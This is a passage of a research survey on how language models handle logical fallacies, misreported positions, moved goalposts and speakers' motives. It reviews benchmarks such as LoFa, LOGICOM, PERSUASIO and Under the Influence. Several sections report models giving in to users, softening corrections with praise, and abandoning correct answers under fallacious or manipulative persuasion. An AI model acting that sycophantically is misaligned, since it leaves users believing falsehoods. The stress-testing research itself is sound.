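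A correct decision doesn't show that a model noticed the fallacy either. In one scene, someone proposes teaching philosophy in high schools, and an opponent replies that a person without systematic training in philosophy can hardly judge the question. The model, playing the proposer, correctly refused to abandon the plan. But it only repeated the benefits of philosophy classes and never mentioned that the opponent had attacked the speaker instead of the proposal. Niu and colleagues found that models often stick to an existing view, or check a claim against what they know, without examining the argument. A model that does this would have made the same decision if the opponent's argument had been good.

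Niu and colleagues also tried a stricter standard, which required DeepSeek-R1 to say that there was a fallacy, name its type, explain the faulty reasoning and state the condition under which it arose. The model's awareness rate fell from 36.03% to 2.10% in the free replies, and from 52.69% to 36.90% after both stages. They take this as further evidence of the gap. But people rarely include all four parts when they reply to a fallacy in everyday conversation, so the drop in the free replies is weak evidence about what the model noticed.

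If models stay silent about fallacies because they were trained to be pleasant, a model without that training should do better. In a comparison focused on emotional fallacies, the untuned version of Llama 3 8B scored 3.8% after both stages, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 9.0%. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because untuned models are bad at playing any role.

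Other researchers look for the cause in how models interpret a conversation. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, offer such an explanation for models' failure to challenge harmful beliefs. Accommodation is a linguist's term for going along with whatever a speaker takes for granted, which keeps a conversation moving. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to mistaken guesses about what the user wants. Models learn from conversations between people, where someone who asks a friend "did I mess up?" may want comfort. But the paper's user study found that people expect different things when they ask a model the same question.

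### Tutors that already know the answer

Telling a model about a flaw in advance is one way to separate noticing the flaw from speaking up about it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this while designing a tutor in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*. They gave GPT-4o a fallacious passage from a US presidential debate, told it that the passage was logically invalid, and asked it to convince a student of this. A second copy of GPT-4o played the student, who defended the passage.

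In 85 of 100 pilot conversations, the tutor ended up agreeing with the student. In 35, it went off topic, for instance by proposing solutions to the political problem mentioned in the passage. It misidentified the fallacy in only 12.

In one conversation about a claim that a candidate had been a "cheerleader for Communist China", the tutor first warned against hasty generalization. It soon began praising the student's observations, and it ended by discussing the complexities of trade policy without returning to the original flaw.

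Shi and colleagues then ran 1,000 conversations for each of three versions of the tutor, with another model, QwQ-32B, as judge. The basic tutor kept its position in 8.7% of them. Adding a list of mistakes to avoid, including giving in to the student, raised this to 48.1%. Their own system, LFTutor, reached 87.9%. It handles each of the student's replies in four steps:

1. It compares the reply with a stored list of points already in dispute, and asks for something new if the student is repeating an example or assumption.
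2. It works out whether the student wants an explanation, has given no evidence, has left out the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim, or has made a complete but faulty argument.
3. It picks one matching response: explain, ask for evidence, question the assumption or refute.
4. A separate check confirms that the draft follows the chosen response and stays on the subject. If it doesn't, the tutor rewrites it.

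In smaller trials, the share of conversations in which the tutor held its position fell to 61% when it could use several responses at once. Without the final check, the share in which it stayed on the subject fell from 84.6% to 66%. Twenty people who argued with both the basic tutor and LFTutor found LFTutor steadier and more helpful, but nobody tested whether they had learned to recognize fallacies.

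The instructions identified the passage as flawed, so ignorance of that can't explain these failures. They show that a model can drop a criticism under mild social pressure, which makes silence in the role-played scenes even harder to interpret. LFTutor's steadiness has its own drawback, because its instructions also include trying not to be convinced, however good the student's argument is.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, did much better without help. In 200 conversations, it kept its position 70% of the time as a basic tutor and stayed on the subject 97% of the time. LFTutor raised the rate of keeping its position to 87% but lowered the rate of staying on the subject to 86%.

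### Newer models and factual errors

*Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) compares how more recent models respond to false statements when they are asked to check them and when they aren't, though it tests factual errors instead of fallacies. It takes false statements from multiple-choice exams and gives them to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. In some prompts, the user asks directly whether the statement is true. In others, a student revising for an exam wants search terms related to the statement, or a professor wants academic papers on it. Because the same statements appear in each kind of prompt, the comparison is cleaner than the one between awareness and detection.

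When nobody asked for a check, the models pushed back in 65.3% of replies. Most models pushed back less than when the user asked directly, though the gap was small for the two Qwen 3.5 models. The models also objected less to a false statement from a textbook than to one from a friend.

Much of the pushback was easy to miss. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back said outright that the statement was wrong. The rest only hinted at it, for example by calling the statement an oversimplification. Of all the replies to students and professors, 29.4% mixed criticism with praise or agreement. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 60.1%. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback.

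The researchers then showed some of these replies to 300 people. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit correction reliably lowered belief in the false statement. Even then, they rated the statement inaccurate less than half the time, and only about 29% of the time after a purely indirect correction. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that began with agreement and then hinted at the error significantly changed beliefs. A user may therefore still believe a false statement after a model has noticed and mentioned the error.

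*Pushback in a Haystack* also gives some reason to think that politeness isn't the whole explanation. Most of the models write out their reasoning before they reply. The two Qwen models used the word "wait" in over 95% of these passages, often as they stopped to check the user's claim, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 2.7%. Tact matters less in this reasoning than in the reply, so models that rarely pause there may not be checking the user's claims.

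When the researchers made models begin their replies with "Wait a minute", a technique from Cheng and colleagues, the models pushed back against false statements more often. For some models in English, pushback became as common as when the user asked directly whether the statement was true. But in some cases, the models also began to object to true statements.

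## Can models tell when a position has been misreported, the goalposts have moved, or a speaker has a motive?

A model can check a statement about history or chemistry against what it learned in training, but it has to check a report of someone's position against what that person said. Menzner and Leidner list 38 kinds of media bias that readers can find in single sentences, but straw men and moved goalposts often can't be detected from one sentence alone.

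To detect misreported positions and moved goalposts, a model has to compare each new turn with a record of what each side has asserted, conceded and withdrawn.

### Keeping a record of commitments

Researchers in formal dialogue theory have developed rules for keeping such a record. In 2006, Henry Prakken described a system for persuasion dialogues, in which two speakers disagree about a claim and each tries to win the other over. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presents a debating platform, PERSUASIO, built on a version of this system. Every sentence counts as one of six moves. In the table, φ is any statement and S is a set of reasons.

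| Move | What the speaker does | Usual replies | Speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim φ | Asserts φ | Ask why, claim the opposite, concede φ, question φ | Add φ |
| why φ | Asks for reasons for φ | Give reasons, retract φ | No change |
| φ since S | Supports φ with S | Ask why, concede or question any reason in S | Add the reasons in S |
| question φ | Asks where the other side stands on φ | Claim φ, claim the opposite, retract φ | No change |
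| concede φ | Accepts the other side's φ | None | Add φ |
| retract φ | Withdraws φ | None | Remove φ |

A speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or by retracting their own.

PERSUASIO uses language models to keep a record of each speaker's statements. A model reads each sentence along with the two turns before it and labels the move the sentence makes. PERSUASIO then uses separate prompts to detect concessions and retractions. The model adds a statement to a speaker's record only if the record doesn't already contain something similar.

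### A goalpost that moves in five turns

Suppose a homeowner gives a model two years of gas bills and asks about a new boiler. Let B be "the boiler is saving gas" and J be "gas use was lower this January than last January".

| Turn | What happens | User's commitments | Model's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user says the boiler isn't saving gas | not-B | None |
| 2 | The model says the bills suggest that it is | not-B | B |
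| 3 | The user promises to accept this if January's use was lower than last year's | not-B; if J, then B | B |
| 4 | The model points out that it fell from 1,400 to 1,100 kWh | not-B; if J, then B | B; J |
| 5 | The user agrees that January was lower, but says one month proves nothing and only a full year of bills would | not-B; if J, then B; J; only a full year could show B | B; J |

After turn 5, the user is committed to J, to "if J, then B", and to not-B. The first two imply B, which contradicts the third. The user could have resolved this by accepting B or by withdrawing the promise made in turn 3. Instead, the user asks for a full year of bills as if January had never been the test.

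This gives a model four things to check: that the speaker promised to accept a conclusion if some condition was met, that the condition was met, that the speaker still rejects the conclusion and asks for something else, and that the speaker never withdrew the promise.

Now suppose that in turn 5 the user says, "I know I said January would settle it, but this January was much milder, so I take that back. I'd want to compare whole years." This retracts "if J, then B", so the user's remaining commitments no longer contradict each other. The user wants the same evidence as in the previous version but hasn't shifted the goalposts, because they openly changed their standard. They also gave a reason that the model can examine, for instance by adjusting the figures for the weather. Someone who openly withdraws one standard after another may still be arguing in bad faith, but the model can't establish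 that from the record alone.

The logic is easy once the record is correct. It's harder to decide whether the user made a promise in turn 3 or only expressed an interest in January's figures. A similarity check like PERSUASIO's could also hide the shift. If the model treats "lower use in January" and "lower use over a year" as roughly the same standard, it won't record the new one.

### Debates with a commitment record

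Robinson, Williams and colleagues used PERSUASIO to run 192 debates about government intervention in the UK. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). Each model had three versions: the model alone, one that split the work of writing a reply among several specialized prompts, and one that did the same and also looked up examples in a collection of political arguments.

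The researchers ranked the debaters by persuasiveness and by wins and losses under the dialogue rules. The nine model versions took the top nine places for persuasiveness, which 3,234 crowdworkers judged by comparing excerpts. In the ranking by wins and losses, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places, while the version of GPT-4o that the crowdworkers found most persuasive fell to thirteenth.

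The second ranking, which Robinson, Williams and colleagues call "logical", mostly measures who gives in. Each model decides for itself whether it has conceded or retracted its opening claim, and a debater who never does either can't lose. If neither side gives in, the debate ends in a draw after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person is taking part. The homeowner in the example could therefore keep inventing new standards and never lose. None of the checks the paper describes compares a speaker's new standard of proof with an old one, so the results don't show whether models notice moved goalposts.

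### Reading commitments in court

*Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models understand what a speaker has committed to. It uses cross-examinations from three American trials, including that of O.J. Simpson. Three annotators labelled about 800 turns. For each answer, they judged whether its content helped the witness's side, harmed it, made no difference, or didn't address the question at all.

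In one exchange, a prosecutor asks an expert on police coercion how many states and courts have refused to accept him as an expert. The expert replies that no state has. The prosecutor asks again about courts, and the expert admits that one court rejected a line of testimony that depended on his. The first answer helps his side and the second harms it, though both are relevant and may be sincere.

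The annotators agreed fairly well on these labels, with a kappa of 0.59. Twelve models and model variants from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the annotators much less, averaging only 0.14. Larger models tended to do better, but reasoning versions often did worse than the ordinary versions. Zheng and colleagues found that the reasoning versions sometimes mistook a witness's attempt to limit the damage for the overall effect of the answer.

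The models agreed with people much more about whether an answer was irrelevant (0.80) or unclear (0.52). High agreement was easier to reach here because most answers had neither fault. A reader can also judge relevance and clarity from one question and its answer, but needs to know what each side is trying to establish to see what the answer commits the witness to.

The human annotators also found some of this hard. Contradictions with earlier testimony were rare, and the annotators' average true positive rate for them was 25%, which means roughly that when one annotator marked a contradiction, another also marked it only a quarter of the time. A benchmark for moved goalposts would need clearer cases than real trials provide, or several acceptable answers for each case.

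### Six judges and a reply on the wrong side

Models sometimes fail at a much simpler task, keeping track of which side a speaker is on. In one task at the 2025 Touché competition for argument systems, programs used retrieved arguments to debate a simulated user. Human annotators marked each reply on the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims, which say that a reply should give the right amount of information (quantity), be true and supported (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). In a second task, models did the marking.

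*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) describes an exchange in which the user argues against a flat-Earth view, citing photographs from space. GPT-4.1 was supposed to argue back, but it replied that although some people find photographs insufficient, navigation and the different stars seen from each hemisphere confirm that the Earth is a spheroid. The annotators failed the reply on all four maxims because it argued the user's own side. All six model judges, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, passed it on all four.

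The reply begins like a rebuttal, and the judges' prompt called it a "counter-argument", so the judges had some reason to assume that it disagreed. The program's task was also awkward, because it could only have disagreed by defending a flat Earth with evidence that the Earth is round. This is a single example, and Miyaguchi and Johnston don't report how often judges failed to notice that a reply argued for the wrong side.

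The judges' overall scores are another reason to distrust them. Their F1 averaged between 0.51 and 0.64 across the four maxims, below the organizers' baseline of 0.67. The baseline had perfect recall on every maxim, as a program would if it passed every reply. The judges did worst on quality, where the annotators passed only about a quarter of the replies.

The judges also tended to agree with each other, especially when they came from the same company. The scores from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had an average correlation of 0.84. Several similar models may therefore make the same mistake when asked whether someone has misreported a position.

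### When the misrepresented person is fooled

Most writers on the straw man assume that its target will notice the distortion, so only an audience can be fooled. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, argues that targets can be fooled too, if they have forgotten the reasons for their position or never managed to put them into words.

In one of her examples, Finn and James disagree about sending their child to a private school. James objects that such schools entrench the advantages of the wealthy, and Finn works out a complex reply. A year later, James says that Finn brushed the objection aside and was rationalizing his snobbery. Finn no longer remembers his argument and comes to believe him. James's account is a straw man even if Finn's original argument was bad.

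The target of an ordinary straw man still remembers the original position and can correct the misreport. If the target is fooled, the false version replaces the real one in their memory, and there may be nobody left to object.

Stevens adds that friendly conversation doesn't reliably protect speakers from being misreported. A sympathetic listener may turn a speaker's half-formed reasons into an argument that makes sense to the listener but leaves out the main point, and the speaker may accept it out of trust. A helpful model could do the same when it tidies up a user's thoughts.

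A user can also misreport what the model itself said earlier. A model with the full conversation can catch this by checking the transcript, which Finn did not have. But if the software has replaced older messages with a summary, or the user is quoting from another session, the model can only reply that it cannot confirm the quotation.

A direct test would quote a model's earlier answer back to it, sometimes accurately and sometimes with a changed word or a missing qualification, and check whether the model corrected only the misquotations. No such benchmark has turned up, though two studies test something related. In one of them, *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), users gave models misleading corrections. Four of the five models then gave the wrong answer more often, while the GPT model hardly changed. The shift was largest for Claude on questions that had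 no answer. These corrections differ from misquotations, which a model can catch by rereading what it wrote.

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), a benchmark for memory in very long conversations, includes questions about topics on which the user has made contradictory statements. The questions are worded naturally and don't mention the earlier conversation, so the model has to recall both statements unprompted. Noticing a moved goalpost requires this kind of recall, but the model would also have to work out whether the user had withdrawn the first statement and whether anyone had met the standard it set.

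### Speakers with something to gain

A commitment record shows what people said, but not why. A financial adviser who earns a commission on a fund may recommend it whether or not it is good, so a sensible listener gives the recommendation less weight.

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models take a speaker's motives into account. They first had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contained. The models then saw another player's estimate, either as deliberate advice or as an answer they had secretly observed. Like people, the models adjusted their estimates more towards the observed answer than towards the advice, since the observed answer wasn't meant to influence them.

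In the second experiment, ten models judged products that someone had recommended. The researchers varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker earned from the recommendation. They compared the models' opinions with those of an ideal listener, who assumes that the speaker values each possible action a by the formula

R(a) = λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

R_L is what the listener gains from the action, R_S is what the speaker gains, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 to 1. The adviser's commission makes no difference if λ is 1, but an adviser with a λ of 0 would recommend the fund regardless of its quality, so the listener learns almost nothing about the fund from the recommendation.

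The correlation with the ideal listener was 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reasoning models did worse, at about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. R1's correlation was 0.79 when R1 itself received the recommendation, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one.

The ideal listener's predictions used each model's own ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. A high correlation therefore means a model applied its opinion of the speaker consistently, whether or not that opinion was accurate.

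The third experiment used transcripts of 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube, with the brand names removed. For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, the correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to 0.31 at best. The models also did worse on longer transcripts, which suggests that other details distracted them.

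The drop probably overstates the problem. Every message was a paid advertisement, so incentives may have varied much less than in the second experiment, and a correlation is harder to detect when one of its causes barely changes. But the reminder helped, so the models weren't fully using what they could work out about the speaker.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Newer models still have trouble with this. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among sites carrying viruses, picking the best offer among listings that included a scam, and choosing the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an outside adviser, with secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

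Without advice, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. Misleading advice lowered their success rate by 41 percentage points on average. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), the average rating was −0.47 for misleading advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The models could often tell that an action was bad when asked, much as they can name fallacies that they don't mention in conversation. There were only 24 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

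Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues attribute the failure to naive trust in the adviser. A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 points. A more elaborate method recovered 36:

1. One prompt extracts the action that the adviser wants.
2. A second prompt rates that action without showing the model the advice. This gives a value v from −1 to 1.
3. A third prompt asks the model what it would do with no advice.
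4. A formula uses v to update λ, here an estimate of how useful the adviser is. If the two actions differ, the program follows the advice only if λ is higher than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds by itself.

If λ starts at 0.5, one positive rating changes it to 0.5 + 0.25v² under the published settings. With τ at 0.7, advice that contradicts the model's choice overrides it only if v is above about 0.89. So in a task with a single decision, the program nearly always ignores contradictory advice. This helps explain why the method also removed most of the benefit of good advice, which raised success by 20 points without the method but only about 3 with it. The simple warning had almost the same drawback.

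### Users who aren't sincere

In these experiments, researchers set the speaker's incentives or gave the adviser a secret goal. Users who ask a loaded question or look for flaws only in studies whose conclusions they dislike seldom reveal a motive so clearly. None of the studies above tests whether a model can recognize motivated reasoning in a user or tell an insincere question from a sincere one.

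Models may also tend to think too well of people. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares people's ratings of four motives, including competitive and prosocial ones, with ratings from Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models. Going by its title, the models reported less malice and more virtue than people did. The models were simulating survey respondents, though, and might judge a real user differently.

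A fair test of motivated reasoning would need to include at least two of the user's reactions. Dora, the coffee drinker, could share one study that finds coffee harmful and another, equally good, that finds it harmless. If she attacks the small sample in the first but accepts the same sample size in the second, there is evidence of a double standard. The test would also need users who criticize both studies, and users who criticize only the unwelcome study because it is worse. Otherwise, a model could score well by treating every criticism of an unwelcome study as a sign of bad faith.

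## Do fallacious arguments talk models out of correct answers?

Fallacious arguments sometimes talk models out of correct answers, but how often depends heavily on the model. In the most direct test, run in mid-2025, straw man arguments led Llama 3.1 405B to abandon more than half of its correct answers on one set of questions, while DeepSeek-V3 abandoned about one in seven. The arguments also contained invented facts, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the fallacies.

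### Debates without a right answer

Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2024) introduced an early benchmark, LOGICOM, in *How Susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* In July and August 2023, they had GPT-3.5 try to persuade a second model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, of 200 claims. The claims came in opposing pairs, for example that declawing a cat should be illegal and that it should be legal. The persuader worked alone in some debates, while in others a helper model rewrote its replies, either to add fallacies or to make the replies fair and convincing.

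GPT-4 agreed with 67% of the claims when a helper supplied the persuader with fallacies, and with 37% when the persuader had no helper. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 37% and 29%. The paper's abstract says that fallacies convinced GPT-4 69% more often and GPT-3.5 41% more often, but the agreement rates give increases of 81% and 28%. Having a helper doesn't explain the difference, because on 28% of the claims the fallacious helper won GPT-4 over and the logical helper failed, while the reverse happened on less than 1%.

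The usual objection is that these topics have no right answer. A model that comes to think the school day should be longer has changed its opinion but hasn't necessarily made a mistake. For this reason, Payandeh and colleagues compared fallacious persuasion with ordinary persuasion instead of marking answers right or wrong.

The opposing pairs do expose one kind of error, which is agreeing with both sides of a topic. GPT-4 agreed with 67% of the claims, an average of 1.34 per pair, so it must have made this error on at least about a third of the topics. There is no way to tell which of its two answers was wrong in those cases.

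### Ten fallacies against known facts

In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced the debatable topics with 1,952 factual questions based on Wikipedia articles. Their benchmark, LoFa, pairs each question with a wrong answer and includes 19,492 arguments for these wrong answers, using ten types of fallacy. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the arguments and checked that each contained the intended fallacy. Its checks agreed with a panel of five people more than 95% of the time.

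The test has three steps:

1. The researchers ask the question, and continue only if the model answers correctly.
2. They assert the wrong answer without giving any reason, for example "I believe Brazil is going to host the 2022 World Cup." If the model accepts this, they drop the question.
3. They present up to three arguments for the wrong answer, all using the same fallacy, and repeat the question after each. They stop if the model chooses the wrong answer.

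The score is called LFR@k, for logical fallacy resistance after k arguments:

LFR@k = valid questions without a wrong answer after k arguments / all valid questions

A question is valid if the model passed the first two steps. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and doesn't accept the bare claim on 600 of those, so 600 questions are valid. The model then changes its answer on 60 of them after the first argument, another 60 after the second and another 30 after the third. LFR@1, the share of valid questions on which the model keeps its answer after one argument, is 540/600, or 90%. LFR@2 is 80%, and LFR@3 is 75%.

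The formula counts "don't know" as resistance. If the model says "don't know" on 50 of the remaining 450 questions, it answers 400 correctly, or 67% of the valid questions. In one conversation, GPT-3.5 correctly said that evidence doesn't support teaching people in their preferred learning style. It answered "don't know" after each of the first two arguments, then gave the wrong answer after a third that cited 31 Nobel Prize-winning physicists.

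The second step also makes it harder to compare models. A model that often accepts bare claims goes into the third step with only its firmest answers, which raises its score.

### Results by model and fallacy

The table gives LFR@3, in percent, for the first of LoFa's four question sets. Equivocation means using a word in two senses as if they were the same.

| Model | Straw man | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | Red herring | All ten fallacies |
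|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.67 | 14.88 | 42.22 | 60.80 | 44.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.88 | 7.84 | 67.28 | 80.66 | 60.46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.29 | 19.26 | 81.07 | 90.38 | 69.59 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.92 | 48.87 | 22.54 | 65.12 | 47.93 |
| GPT-4 | 61.49 | 65.31 | 39.20 | 85.14 | 70.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.49 | 92.20 | 74.04 | 96.52 | 90.36 |

Larger Llama models resisted better, averaging about 60% for the 8B model, 70% for the 70B and 77% for the 405B across all four question sets. But size hardly helped against equivocation, where even the largest model averaged only 29%. DeepSeek-V3 did best on the three multiple-choice sets, while GPT-4 did better on yes/no questions, scoring 91% to DeepSeek-V3's 79%.

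Shen and colleagues conclude that models are weaker against fallacies that distract or distort than against those with faulty reasoning. The red herring doesn't fit this pattern, because it is a distraction but Llama 3.1 405B resisted it better than any other fallacy on the first question set. The pattern comes mostly from straw men, equivocation and, in the GPT models, appeals to authority.

Llama 70B's World Cup conversation shows how equivocation works. The model first named Qatar as the host. The persuader argued that Brazil had "hosted" the tournament spiritually, through its fans and football culture, and then that Brazil had supplied the most players. The model kept its answer both times, though it offered to call Brazil the "spiritual host". After a third argument, about Brazilian broadcasting rights, it conceded that Brazil was hosting "in a sense" and chose Brazil when asked again.

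The model may have lost track of the fact, or it may have accepted the persuader's definition of "host" and used it to answer. Either way, a user who wanted to know where the tournament took place would get the wrong answer.

GPT-4 was vulnerable to false authority. It correctly said when the first train ran in America and kept its answer when given a false claim with no argument behind it. It then changed its answer after a single argument that cited two invented sources, a white paper "endorsed by Harvard" and the chief historian of a Smithsonian rail institute. Shen and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings taught the model to defer to such cues, but they didn't test this. On the other three question sets, GPT-4 resisted appeals to authority 71% to 79% of the time.

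Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its scores on the first question set by 7 to 13 points against most fallacies, with the largest gain against the straw man. Its score against appeals to authority fell by about two points.

Shen and colleagues also examined Llama 3.1 8B's predictions layer by layer. A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which word it would produce if it stopped at each one. In two conversations where the model abandoned the correct answer, words such as "none" and "neither" were the most probable from layers 20 to 25, and the wrong answer was the most probable after that. In one where it kept the correct answer, "none" had a much lower probability, and the right name emerged at layer 29 instead of layer 23. Three conversations are too few to show that models usually abandon correct answers this way.

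### Fallacies mixed with false evidence

Before writing the arguments, DeepSeek-R1 generated made-up supporting facts. For the claim that silicon is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, it produced a fictitious "Granite Analysis Project" that put silicon at 55.4% and oxygen at 27.3%. The prompt for writing the arguments included these made-up facts along with true ones from Wikipedia. When a model changes its answer, the cause may therefore be the bad reasoning, the false evidence or both.

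Appeals to authority show the problem most clearly. People reasonably rely on experts, and real testimony from the chief historian of a national museum about the date of the first train would be a reason to reconsider. GPT-4 treated a nonexistent historian as real, which is more a factual error than a logical one.

Two simpler arguments separate the possible causes:

- "Surveys show that the crust is 55% silicon and 27% oxygen, so silicon is the most abundant element." The reasoning is valid, but the figures are false.
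- "Sand and granite contain a lot of silicon, so silicon is the most abundant element." The premise is true, but the reasoning is bad.

A controlled experiment would test both kinds alongside the mixed arguments. It couldn't include valid arguments from true premises, because those never lead to a false answer. LoFa tests neither kind separately. The bare claim in step 2 is no substitute, since it is short and gives no reasons. The researchers also don't measure how often a model changes its answer when they ask again three times without giving an argument.

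In a supplementary experiment, models' resistance depended on who wrote the arguments as well as on the type of fallacy. When GPT-4 replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the writer, the three models tested resisted better, by roughly 3 to 12 points on average. GPT-4's own score against appeals to authority on the first question set rose from 39% to 74%, so its weakness depends a great deal on how the appeal is written and what the invented experts say. The experiment can't separate the effect of the invented facts from that of the arguments built on them, because changing the writer changed both.

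An experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests that the missing control is feasible. They asked models to argue for false answers and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether the arguments were logically sound. About 25% of DeepSeek-V3's arguments and 9% of GPT-4's passed. Arguments like the ones that passed could have served as a comparison if people had checked that the reasoning was valid.

LOGICOM has the same problem, because the prompt for its fallacious helper lists "false information" among the fallacies to use. That helper could therefore invent evidence, while the logical helper was supposed to be fair.

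Other studies control for some features of an argument. *Who Flips?* (2026) has a model write an argument for a wrong answer, then shows it that argument in a new session after it has answered correctly. To measure the effect of length, the study varies the argument's length while keeping the question and the wrong answer the same. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) separates fluency from truth by inserting stray statements into reasoning that a model has to judge. Some are true, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, and others are false versions of the same facts. But the statements are irrelevant to the question, so the false ones aren't evidence for a wrong answer.

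Research offers stronger support for the claim that polished false evidence can persuade models without obvious sophistry. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to turn real news articles into false claims and invent evidence for them. One copy of the model drafted the evidence, another checked it for conflicts with known facts, and a third rewrote it to remove those conflicts. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

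GPT-5's average rating for the most obviously false claims rose from 1.19 without evidence to 2.86 with it. Its average rating for the subtlest distortions rose from 1.94 to 3.91. Less refined evidence from an earlier method barely changed the ratings, and slightly lowered them for the subtlest distortions.

The claims were about the news, which a model often can't check from memory. Human experts also found 89.5% of the evidence credible, so a higher rating was often reasonable. The study shows that false evidence can mislead a strong model, but not that it can make the model abandon an answer it already knows.

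Some of LoFa's examples suggest that false evidence is only part of the explanation. The straw man arguments about silicon contain few invented facts. One includes the correct figure for oxygen, 46% of the crust by weight, followed by the claim that weight is the wrong measure and that silicon matters more to the structure of rocks. This argument persuades by changing the question, and it is closer to equivocation than to a straw man, which may be why the Llama models did badly against both.

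### Noticing a straw man and resisting one

The straw man was one of the most effective fallacies in LoFa, yet it was among the easier ones to notice in the conversations that Niu and colleagues tested. Models seldom noticed red herrings in those conversations but mostly resisted them well in LoFa.

The two tests measure different things, because a model can resist a red herring without noticing it. One of LoFa's examples changes the subject from the Earth's crust to asteroid impacts, which gives the model no reason to change its answer. A model that ignores the asteroids and still answers "oxygen" passes LoFa's test, but Niu and colleagues would count it as unaware of the fallacy.

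A model can also recognize a trick and still give in. In the World Cup conversation, Llama 70B called the persuader "a master of semantic pivots" in the reply where it conceded.

The straw men also differ. In the role-played scenes, another character distorts what the model's character has just said. LoFa's arguments were written in advance, so they misrepresent unnamed "proponents" of the correct answer instead. A model could be good at defending its own words and still accept a false account of someone else's.

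### Persuasion over several turns

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six small or older models on 1,236 yes/no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. GPT-4o also wrote the persuasive messages, which used repetition, logical argument, credibility or emotion. After each of up to four messages, the researchers asked the question again separately, because a model may write a polite objection to an argument and still change its answer.

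They call their score robustness:

robustness = 100% − share of all questions that went from a right answer to a wrong one

The table gives robustness in percent, averaged over the four kinds of message.

| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
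| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

The smallest model changed its answers quickly, with 82.5% of the changes coming after the first message. But larger models didn't always do better. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 49.3%, while the 72B version averaged only 32.5%, mainly because of the hate speech questions, which often have no objectively right answer. The larger model did slightly better on general knowledge.

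The formula also favours models that start with fewer correct answers. Suppose one model initially answers 100 out of 100 questions correctly, another answers 60 correctly, and each then loses half of its correct answers. Their robustness scores are 50% and 70%. LFR@k avoids this by leaving out questions that the model got wrong at the start.

When Huang and colleagues rewrote the messages to include statistics, robustness fell in only 7 of the 18 combinations of model and subject and rose in the other 11. The largest drop was for GPT-4o mini on medicine, from 42.9% to 28.2%. If false figures were what persuaded the models, robustness should have fallen more often. But this isn't a clean test, because the rewriting also changed the wording, and a human annotator found that some of the statistics contradicted each other.

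Asking models to give a confidence score with each answer often made them easier to persuade. Average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations, and for GPT-4o mini it fell by almost 19 points overall. But Mistral 7B gained 36 points on general knowledge in the basic version of the test. Confidence usually declined step by step before a model changed its answer.

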